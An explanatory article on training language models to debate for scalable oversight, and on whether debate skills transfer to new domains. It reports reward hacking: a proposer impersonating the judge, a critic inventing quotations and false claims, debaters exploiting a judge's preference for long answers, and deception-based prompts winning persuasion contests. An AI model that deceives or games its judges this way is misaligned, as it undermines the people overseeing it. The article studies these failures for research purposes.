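# Cross-domain transfer of skills learned by debate-trained language models

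## How models are trained to debate, and what would count as transfer

In AI research, debate is a training method in which two copies of a language model argue over a question before a judge, whose verdict is used as the reward. The judge is a person or another model, usually weaker than the debaters. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. A judge who could not find the error in a long proof alone may still recognize it once a debater points to the line.

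Nearly every experiment on debate has used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to check whether the judge decided well. But anyone who has the answers can train a model on them directly, without debate. Debate is needed for questions whose answers nobody can check, so its usefulness depends largely on transfer, meaning whether a gain from training on one kind of task also appears on another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported gains from debate training in mathematics and named transfer to domains without checkable answers as the most critical open question.

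### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem because Alice had an incentive to raise it.

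The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training agents to win also trains them to tell the truth. The proposal treats the claim as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting.

They did offer some theoretical support, by analogy with complexity theory. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a single agent gives it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. If two agents debate and both play perfectly, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

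For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number x, and how many of those are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If x has n binary digits, this takes about n rounds, whereas checking every number below x would take about 2^n tests.

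The theorem is about perfect play before a given judge, so it gives no reason to expect or rule out transfer when a model that has learned to debate well on one set of questions is given a different set. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues". OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, lists distributional shift (a change between the inputs a system trained on and those it receives later) among the problems that debate does not attempt to address.

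Language models could not hold such a debate in 2018, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of an image. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The truthful player won on 88.9 percent of the images. Comparing the two results slightly overstates the benefit of debate, since the judge now had two digits to choose between instead of ten. When the players did not commit to a digit in advance, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, the truthful player won on 74.4 percent.

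The players in this experiment chose their pixels by searching through possible games, so they learned nothing that could transfer to another domain. The judge, however, had trained only on random pixels and still did well on pixels that one player had selected to mislead it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Experiments with language models keep the basic structure of the debate game but vary the details. Usually one model plays both debaters, with a different prompt for each side. This is self-play, a method that had already produced very strong Go programs. The opponent improves along with the player, so the two stay about equally strong. After each debate, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that winning arguments become more likely and losing ones less likely.

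The experimenters calculated each debater's reward from the judge's output. For the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic gave debater A the judge's logit for answer A minus its logit for answer B, and gave debater B the negative of that number. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference between the two logits equals the logarithm of the odds, so if the judge puts 80 percent on answer A and 20 percent on answer B, debater A receives ln 4, or about 1.4, and debater B receives −1.4. Radhakrishnan also added a score for each argument from a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, but further experiments gave similar results without it. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for a verdict eight times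 and averaged the votes, so a player who won six of the eight votes received 0.75 and the other received 0.25.

Neither calculation uses the correct answer, so debaters can in principle train on any question, including questions nobody knows the answer to, as long as there is some reason to trust the judge.

The 2018 agents chose their own answers and could defend the same one. Many later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to measure how often the judge picks correctly. In the 2026 mathematics experiments, a proposer writes a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong.

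Testing whether the opponent matters requires a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as that comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, which has an even chance of being correct. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right because raters cannot catch its mistakes. Because of the even split, a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time, which makes consultancy rather easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called it a likely weak baseline for this reason and also compared debate with a judge answering alone.

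The debaters need some advantage over the judge, or the judge could manage without them. One such advantage is an information gap, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions, and let the judge see only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. In 91 percent of cases, the judges' opening estimate lay between 45 and 55 percent, so they did depend on the debate.

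Under a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason about it better, as when a strong model debates a mathematics problem and a weak model judges. Irving and colleagues had proposed the information gap, in which debaters know more than the judge, as a stand-in for this because the systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues argued that experiments should move on to real differences in capability, since future systems will probably reason better than people as well as having read more.

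The kind of gap between debater and judge probably matters a lot for transfer. When the judge can't see the story being debated, a debater can win by finding the right quotation, and the judge can do well by checking whether the quotation supports the claim. Neither skill seems likely to help with an equation that everyone can already see.

Debate training setups differ in how they use the answer key, the list of correct answers. Anthropic's 2023 runs used it to train the judge, through supervised learning, to predict the correct answer from the question, the options and the arguments. The debaters' own rewards did not depend on the key. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's weights fixed and used the key only to measure results. For comparison, they also ran verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks each final answer against the key to set the reward, without a judge.

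### What training can change, and how far a test can move

Debate training can improve the debater's arguing, the judge's judging or the proposer's answers, and a gain in one is weak evidence of gains in the others. A debater can become more persuasive while its judge stays just as easy to fool, and a judge can get better at weighing arguments even if debaters don't improve at making them. A proposer trained against a critic on many thousands of problems may just give better answers, which is what most users would want. Irving and colleagues pointed out that nobody has to run the debate after training, because the agent can simply state its answer.

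It can be hard to tell which part of the training produced an improvement. In the 2026 experiments, a single set of weights was trained as both proposer and critic, so better solutions might come from practice at solving problems or at finding faults in solutions.

A test can also depart from the training conditions to very different degrees:

- **New questions.** The task stays the same and only the items change. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on one portion of QuALITY and tested them on 433 questions from another.
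- **New subject.** A model that trained on short stories might debate physics, or one that trained on mathematics might answer questions about everyday life.
- **New answer format.** Picking between two given options is a different job from writing a solution from scratch, and a list of options tells the judge a lot about where to look.
- **New kind of gap.** The hidden text disappears, for instance, and the debaters have to rely on reasoning better than the judge.
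- **New judge.** Arnesen and colleagues showed their debates to a second model, which had played no part in the training, to see whether the arguments worked on it too.
- **No key.** A question in philosophy may have neither a list of options nor an agreed answer, and then judge accuracy is not even defined.

Success on held-out questions shows that a model has learned more than the questions it trained on. Transfer requires the gain to appear on a different kind of task, and such tasks tend to differ in several ways at once. Moving from stories to mathematics changes the subject, the gap between debaters and judge, and often the answer format, so if the gain vanishes, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

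### A frozen judge on a new task

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, as a possible next step, an experiment that would test transfer fairly directly.

1. Collect several tasks with reliable answer keys. Train a debater on them by self-play, and use the keys to teach the judge how to evaluate the arguments.
2. Check on held-out questions from the same tasks that the debater argues better and the judge decides better.
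3. Choose a new task that also has a key, but put the key aside. Freeze the judge.
4. Train a debater on the new task by self-play, with the frozen judge's verdicts as the only reward. Radhakrishnan thought that this debater should probably not share weights with the earlier one.
5. Take out the key and count how often the judge was right.

If the method works, the judge's accuracy on the new task should rise as the debater improves, even though the judge is no longer being trained. The design simulates the situation debate is meant for, in which people have answers for some subjects and need them for others. Because an answer key for the new task does exist, the experimenters can check afterwards whether the method worked.

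Freezing the judge also addresses an objection that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. They warned that training the agents and the judge together would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes that someone already knows the truth during the game. This objection applies to Anthropic's 2023 work, which trained the judge alongside the debaters on questions with an answer key. If the judge is frozen and the key is kept out of training, no model that learns from the new task has access to its answers.

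The experiment tests the judge's transfer much more than the debater's, because the debater is trained afresh on the new task and doesn't need to retain any of its old debating skill. This seems reasonable, since self-play needs no answer key and debaters can therefore always train on the questions of interest. The judge was trained with answer keys, so it can't be trained further where there are none. Testing whether the debater's skills transfer would require freezing the debater too and having it argue on the new task without further training. A proposer can be tested more simply, by giving it the new questions and marking its answers.

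The new debater may learn to exploit the frozen judge's weaknesses, because it trains against a fixed target, possibly for a long time, in a subject that is new to the judge. Experimenters should therefore track accuracy throughout training, since an early rise could be followed by a collapse. For practical use, Michael and colleagues instead recommended continuing to supervise the AI judge with human judgments as debate moves into new domains. That is probably safer, but if the judge keeps training in the new domain, the experiment can no longer show whether what it learned in the old one transferred.

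Others on the project saw the same gap. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, listed cross-domain transfer among the next steps for AI debaters. In the recorded talk of the same title, Bowman said one of the big assumptions behind debate was that judges could train extensively where people can check the answers and then cope with a domain "significantly harder and more alien". Bowman called whether they could "a big open question". In Anthropic's own results from that year, judge accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent on held-out questions from the same reading-comprehension task, but the results don't include a new task.

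### Measuring what carries over

A debater's win rate is the easiest number to report, but it measures persuasiveness rather than truth. To compute it, Arnesen and colleagues had every trained version of the model debate every other version. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides in between, and a debater won if the judge's average confidence in it over the two rounds was above 50 percent. Swapping sides is fair to the debaters, since some answers are easier to defend than others, but it also cancels any advantage from defending the correct answer.

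Debaters' win rates can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. If a judge always preferred the longer speech, debaters would learn to write at length and later versions would beat earlier ones, but the judge would pick the correct answer no more often than chance. Arnesen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained consultants: the judge went from siding with them 36 percent of the time to 50 percent, but became no more accurate. In the 2026 mathematics experiments, a proposer trained without a critic earned increasing reward while its answers got worse, and it began writing comments that impersonated the judge.

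Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key, is the measure to use for debaters and judges. Arnesen and colleagues measured it by having each model debate a copy of itself, so neither side was stronger. The corresponding measure for proposers is the share of their own answers that match the key.

Judge accuracy can be misleading because the judge may have learned the answer before the debate. Michael and colleagues warned that an AI judge built on a model similar to the debaters might answer from what was stored in its weights and give little weight to the arguments. The QuALITY stories they used are in the public domain and online, so they were quite possibly in a language model's training data. A blind judge, which is given the question and the options but no debate, controls for this. Before any training, Anthropic's blind judge scored 67.2 percent on two-option questions,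 where guessing gives 50, so the debate contributed much less to a judge's score of 73 percent than that figure alone suggests. This control matters even more when the subject changes, because a judge with more knowledge of chemistry than of history will differ in accuracy between the two, whatever it has learned about judging debates.

The remaining difficulty is that skills learned without debate can also transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both. On average, they gained 11.08 percent on mathematics tasks and 5.82 percent on code tasks, and lost 0.27 percent on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge. If a debate-trained model improves at code after practising mathematics, debate may therefore not be the cause. The model has to be compared with one that had the same training without the debate. *Learning from Self-Debate*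 (2026) makes this kind of comparison between models that learned to debate on mathematics and a model trained on mathematics with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that involves no debate. The right control depends on which part of the debate training is being tested.

| Part under test | What to measure | Matched training without debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Judge accuracy on its debates, with the judge held fixed | A consultant that trains against the same judge |
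| Judge | Judge accuracy on debates between fixed debaters | A blind judge that trains on the same questions |
| Proposer | Share of its answers that match the key | A proposer that trains on the same judge's verdicts, with no critic |

With a control in place, the calculation is short. Debate's own gain on a task is the change in accuracy under debate training minus the change under the matched training. The retained share is debate's own gain on the new task divided by its own gain on the old one:

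- own gain = (change with debate training) − (change with matched training)
- retained share = (own gain on the new task) ÷ (own gain on the old task)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Debate training | Matched training without debate | Debate's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | 70 → 78 | 70 → 72 | 8 − 2 = 6 points |
| New task | 62 → 65 | 62 → 64 | 3 − 2 = 1 point |

The retained share is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percent. Without the control, the result would have been 3 ÷ 8, or about 38 percent, even though any training of that length would have produced two of the three points gained on the new task.

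A ratio like this can mislead. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics and multiplies by 100, without subtracting a control's gain. One model, trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, scored +741.5 on other reasoning tasks. Another, trained with reinforcement learning, scored +79.6, even though it did better on three of the four benchmarks used to calculate the index. The first model's score was so high partly because it had improved only slightly at mathematics, which made the denominator small. The rest came from a single planning benchmark, where training raised its score from a low 10.7 percent to 69.3 percent, a relative gain of more than 500 percent.

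Using percentage points instead of relative gains removes the second distortion but not the first. If debate's gain on the old task is close to zero, the retained share can take almost any value, so both gains should always be reported alongside it. Sampling error is also a concern in experiments of this size. On a test of 500 questions, the size of Anthropic's validation set, an accuracy of 65 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is twice the gain on the new task in the invented example.

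## What debaters learn from reading comprehension

The first language models that researchers trained to debate for scalable oversight argued about short stories. Anthropic's debaters in 2023 and those of Arnesen and colleagues in 2024 both debated questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. A 2025 project that improved debaters' prompts instead of their weights also used QuALITY. Much of the early evidence about trained debaters therefore comes from one kind of question, and the habits that win those debates may depend on how that task works.

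### A story that the judge cannot read

QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about long texts. The stories used in the debate experiments are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI. English teachers with test-writing experience wrote the questions. A question was kept only if a second person with unlimited time chose the same answer as the writer, and fewer than half of five people who had only skimmed the text for 45 seconds answered correctly. These checks left questions that have an agreed answer but need careful reading.

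Each question comes with four options. Anthropic and Arnesen et al. kept two of them, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees the question, the two options and whatever the debaters write.

A debater could easily invent a sentence that the judge cannot look up, so a program checks the quotations. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan told the debater to put every quotation between tags. The program relabelled a quotation as verified if its words appeared in the story and as unverified if they did not, even when the model had only made a harmless copying mistake. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Arnesen and colleagues used a similar check.

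One debate is about why a family is travelling through space. Debater A argues that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a character named Reba, who looks forward to a "good-sized community" and plenty of babies. Debater B argues that they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about making a hundred million dollars. A program can confirm that a character spoke these words, but it can't determine whether they explain the journey. The judge has to decide that without seeing the surrounding pages.

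### Anthropic's debaters in 2023

Radhakrishnan trained fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 questions and kept another 500 for testing. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan hoped that a good opening speech would keep many of the benefits of debate by answering the most obvious objections in advance. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, as described in the previous section.

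Radhakrishnan rated the debaters with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and found that they became more persuasive during training. Their scores rose further when they wrote several speeches and submitted the one the judge found most convincing. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and got the impression that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side.

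But the judge did not clearly become more accurate as the debaters improved. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the Elo scores of equally matched debaters and found no strong effect. The rise in judge accuracy described in the previous section comes from comparing successive versions of the judge, averaged over all the debaters, so it reflects the judge's training. Radhakrishnan suspected that the lack of a strong effect had more to do with the limits of models at the time than with debate itself.

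Differences in skill between the two debaters seriously affected the judge's accuracy, so a persuasive debater with the wrong answer had an advantage over a weaker one with the right answer. The most trained judge was less affected than the earlier ones, though Radhakrishnan still saw clear room for improvement.

### Training a small model to win

Arnesen and colleagues tried again with public models and with two turns, so that debaters could answer each other. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, that could read texts as long as these stories. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. It was much more capable than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story.

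Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Of these, 564 came from human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, and 2,010 came from experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote 32 candidates for each speech and submitted the best. The training data also included 1,716 ordinary instructions with responses, so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions.

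Next, the imitation model debated itself to produce training data. In an ordinary debate it is hard to know which speech deserves the credit for a win, so they used a method called branching rollouts. Suppose debater A is the one being scored:

1. In the first turn, A writes two alternative speeches, X and Y, and B writes one. The debate splits into two versions, one that opens with X and one that opens with Y.
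2. In the second turn, A again writes two alternatives in each version. There are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in A's answer for each.
4. Each second-turn speech gets the judge's confidence in the one debate that contains it. X and Y each get the average of the two debates that they opened.

For example, if the debates that opened with X ended at 0.70 and 0.60, and those that opened with Y ended at 0.50 and 0.40, X scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.45. Each tree yields three pairs of speeches to compare: X with Y, and one pair in each branch. Arnesen and colleagues built a tree for each side of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs.

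They trained on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the better one, without training a separate reward model. The standard version records only which response was better. Arnesen and colleagues also had the scores, so they could tell the model how much better it was. For speeches X and Y with scores r(X) and r(Y), the calculation is:

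- target preference = σ(γ·r(X) − γ·r(Y))
- model's preference = σ(β·[log(p(X)/q(X)) − log(p(Y)/q(Y))])
- loss = H(target preference, model's preference) + α·S

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that the model in training would write X at that point in the debate is p(X), and q(X) is the same probability for the imitation model. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two preferences match. S is an ordinary fine-tuning loss that encourages the model to write the better speech. (The formula in the paper instead adds α times that speech's probability. Read literally, this would push the probability down, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) For debaters, γ was 7, β was 0.5 and α was 0.005.

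With the scores above, the target is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. At the start of training p and q are equal, so the model's preference is σ(0) = 0.50. To match the target, the expression in square brackets has to reach 1.4/0.5 = 2.8, so the probability of X relative to Y must grow by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16. After that, the first term stops raising this ratio. Standard DPO would keep raising it, because it sets the target at 1 for every pair, however close the scores.

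The score in this formula could also have been a logit, as at Anthropic, but debaters trained on logits won only 42 percent of their debates against debaters trained on plain probabilities, possibly because logits exaggerate changes near certainty. When the judge's confidence moves from 0.50 to 0.60, the logit rises by about 0.4, but a move from 0.89 to 0.99 raises it by 2.5. A logit reward therefore gives a lot of weight to debates that the judge has nearly decided.

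Arnesen and colleagues ran the whole cycle twice. The second time, they added new pairs from the improved model to the old ones and trained again, starting from the imitation model.

### More wins and somewhat better verdicts

Before testing on the 433 held-out questions, Arnesen and colleagues had removed any question whose story appeared in the training transcripts.

The imitation model won 31 percent of its debates against an average opponent from the set of checkpoints, and the fully trained model won 67 percent. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the imitation model 82.5 percent of the time. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model than with the imitation model, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants did not produce such a gain.

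Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation model which answer it would prefer to defend, and called a question easy if it chose the correct one. The model chose correctly 66 percent of the time. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7 percent of the time after a debate and 56.7 percent after hearing a single consultant.

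The judge hears two cases in a debate but only one from a consultant, so debate might help just by providing more information. To separate this from the effect of debaters competing, Arnesen and colleagues also presented the consultants' speeches in pairs. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
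| A case for each answer, read separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between the single consultant and the debate came from letting the judge hear both sides and compare them. The other two came from what the debaters gained by training against an opponent and replying to it.

### What changed in the speeches

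The trained debaters' speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than those of the imitation model. The consultants used 70 percent fewer quotations, though this change was barely significant. They also became repetitive, and 98 percent of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant during training. This may partly explain why its judge did not benefit from stronger debaters, since a judge that can't see the story can use every extra passage. This explanation is a guess, because the two projects also differed in model, reward, judge and number of turns.

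The original argument for debate was that a lie should lose because the opponent can refute it. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. Some second speeches read like rebuttals, but they had no clear effect on the judge's decisions. When the researchers trained separate models for one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply, the judge was just as accurate as with two turns. The researchers could not tell whether the debaters were bad at refutation or the judge ignored it.

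Having an opponent during training still seems to have mattered. In a one-turn debate, the judge reads two speeches written independently. It also does so when two consultants' cases appear side by side, so the two conditions differ only in training. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate in both. During the second half, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. A plausible explanation is that a debater who makes an unsupported claim will often lose to a rival speech that includes a quotation, whereas a consultant's claim is never compared with a rival speech during training.

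### A different judge for the same stories

Arnesen and colleagues tested the speeches on a second judge, GPT-4o, which they had not trained for the task, and compared the resulting win rates with those from the training judge. For debaters, the two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.98, so versions that did well with one judge also did well with the other. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned some tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

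This is evidence of transfer to a new judge, but the task was the same. GPT-4o read arguments about the same stories, with the same two options, and it could not see the text either. A debater who quotes more helps any reader who cannot see the text.

The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gain. It would have stayed the same if every version's advantage had halved under GPT-4o. It also compares win rates, which can agree because two judges make the same mistakes, and this seems a real possibility for two models from the same company. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models that had learned to fool either of two judges with wrong answers also partly fooled a judge from another model family, while those that had learned to fool a third judge hardly did. It also describes a study by Zhou in which models trained on grade-school mathematics won more approval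 from a judge without becoming more accurate, and their errors fooled judges from other families too. In the 2024 study, accuracy under the training judge did rise, so shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation there. One would have to compare GPT-4o's verdicts with the answer key to know whether they improved as the debaters did.

Later work with untrained debaters suggests that it is worth checking separately for each judge whether debate helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, with no passage hidden from the judge. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could still be chance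 (p = .068). Most of the weaker models they tried as judges did not improve nearly as much as people did.

### Evolving prompts instead of training weights

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about generalization. It introduces DebateQD, a method that improves a debater's prompts without changing the model's weights. Versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters played the debaters and the judge, and also wrote the new prompts.

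The process started with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One told the debater to use logical deduction, another told it to lie, and another said that its father had died the day before. The prompts competed in debates over QuALITY questions. After each round, the worse half of each family dropped out and the model wrote variations on the rest. As a control, one family of deliberately bad advice kept its losers instead. This continued for 20 generations.

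Reedi and colleagues ran the process with two different goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt scored well if its debater beat other debaters, whether or not it had the correct answer. Under the truth goal, the prompts for the two sides formed a team and scored well if the judge chose correctly. At the end, they took the 15 best prompts from each run and measured the generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means good accuracy on the old questions did not carry over to the new ones.

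| Training questions | 7B: persuasion / truth | 32B: persuasion / truth | 72B: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 / 11.67 | 1.52 / 3.33 | −7.11 / 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 / 4.67 | −1.92 / 0.00 | −2.27 / −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 / 4.75 | 0.04 / 2.45 | −0.71 / 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 / 0.22 | −0.29 / −1.90 | −0.41 / 2.77 |

Persuasion had the lower gap in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest difference, 13.94 percentage points, came from the smallest model, with only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions, the difference for that model was about half a point, and truth had the lower gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

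Reedi and colleagues concluded that competition to persuade leads to more transferable reasoning, but luck in selecting prompts is a simpler explanation for much of the result. The truth goal selects the prompts that produced the most correct verdicts on a few questions. With three questions, some of those prompts will just have been lucky, and their accuracy will fall on new questions. The persuasion goal doesn't use the answer key, so it can't favor prompts that were lucky in this way. Prompts chosen at random would also have a gap of about zero between their accuracy on the original questions and on new ones.

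Accuracy on the new questions is a better measure because it shows how useful the prompts are. Reedi and colleagues found that prompts selected for persuasion often matched or exceeded those selected for truth on this measure, so selecting without an answer key lost little or no accuracy. In one run, a prompt's Elo score correlated strongly (0.89) with its accuracy on new questions, but the correlation included the family of deliberately bad prompts, which probably made it look stronger.

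Optimizing for persuasion also had a drawback. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model, prompts based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues advised against using persuasion as the only goal.

Reedi and colleagues tested the prompts only on QuALITY, so the generalization in their title is to new questions of the same kind. The model that wrote the prompts was instructed to make them work for many topics, and it would have been easy to test them in debates about another subject, such as physics.

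### Debating without a passage

Quoting was the habit that changed most in the 2024 debaters. Its value depended on the judge not having the text and on a program guaranteeing that the quotations were real. In a mathematics debate, a debater can still quote the line where a solution goes wrong, but it has to find the error first, and searching a story for a useful passage seems poor practice for that.

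The same reward can also teach a debater to invent quotations if nothing penalizes doing so. In the 2026 mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried a weakened judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to make up quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The critic had not trained on QuALITY, so this was not a failure of transfer, but it suggests that the earlier debaters quoted honestly in large part because a program checked their quotations.

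The habit of giving the judge more material helps when the judge has read nothing, but it too may not carry over well. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long answers. They had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words.

Refutation seems more likely to transfer, since finding a flaw in an argument does not require a hidden text, but it is the skill for which the 2024 study found the least evidence. The 2026 results are a little more encouraging. Letting the proposer reply to the critic made no difference with the standard judge, but with the weakened judge it made verdicts more reliable and the proposer's answers more accurate. Replies may matter most when the judge can't work out the answer alone. The proposer's replies were flawed as arguments, though, with bold type,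 capital letters and accusations against the critic.

Debaters might also carry over a more general habit of avoiding claims that a rival can easily make look empty. The one-turn comparison suggests that they learn this from competition even when they never reply to each other. The habit is not specific to stories, but without a passage, a debater needs another way to support its claims, and QuALITY gives it no practice at finding one.

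Arnesen and colleagues did not test transfer directly, which would have meant trying their trained debater on another subject. They also warned that access to a hidden text may be a poor substitute for better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues later trained new debaters on mathematics from the start, so their results don't show whether practice on stories would have helped.

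## Whether debate helps when the judge can see the whole problem

The debaters trained on QuALITY won largely by supplying passages that the judge could not otherwise read. On a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so a debate helps only if the debaters notice something the judge has missed. This limits how far a debating skill can transfer. Suppose a judge marks 80 percent of solutions correctly with or without a debate, however good the debaters are. A debater could then apply every skill it learned from stories without improving the verdicts.

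The experiments below estimate this limit with untrained debaters, which are models that researchers told to argue a case but did not reward for winning. The results show how much debate helps a judge before debate training. Training might make debate more helpful, and Kenton and colleagues later tried such training in mathematics with reinforcement learning.

### When the judge cannot read the passage

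Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates were mainly about QuALITY stories that the judges, both people and language models, could not read. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, they had it write several versions of a speech and kept the best one, or had a model criticize a draft for the debater to revise. As both debaters became more persuasive, the judges chose the correct answer more often.

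Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper that Khan's judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate did not help. On a few datasets where the judge could see everything, Khan and colleagues found that debate did no better than letting the judge answer alone. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so this did not test whether debate helps a weaker judge.

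### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran that test on nine tasks in 2024, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article. One was QuALITY, another was a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third was a version of GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, in which the article was an expert's explanation of the answer.

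Five other tasks gave the judge the same text as the debaters:

- GPQA without the explanations
- MMLU, which covers school and college subjects
- grade-school mathematics, where each debater defended a short program that computed an answer
- logic puzzles, which state some rules about an invented character and ask what follows
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions

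The ninth task used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, with three rounds and a limit of 150 words per turn. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

| Judge | Only debaters see the article | Everyone sees the same text | Images |
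|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded from those two judges' results that debate gives little or no advantage when the judge can see the whole problem. Even on the reading tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the article.

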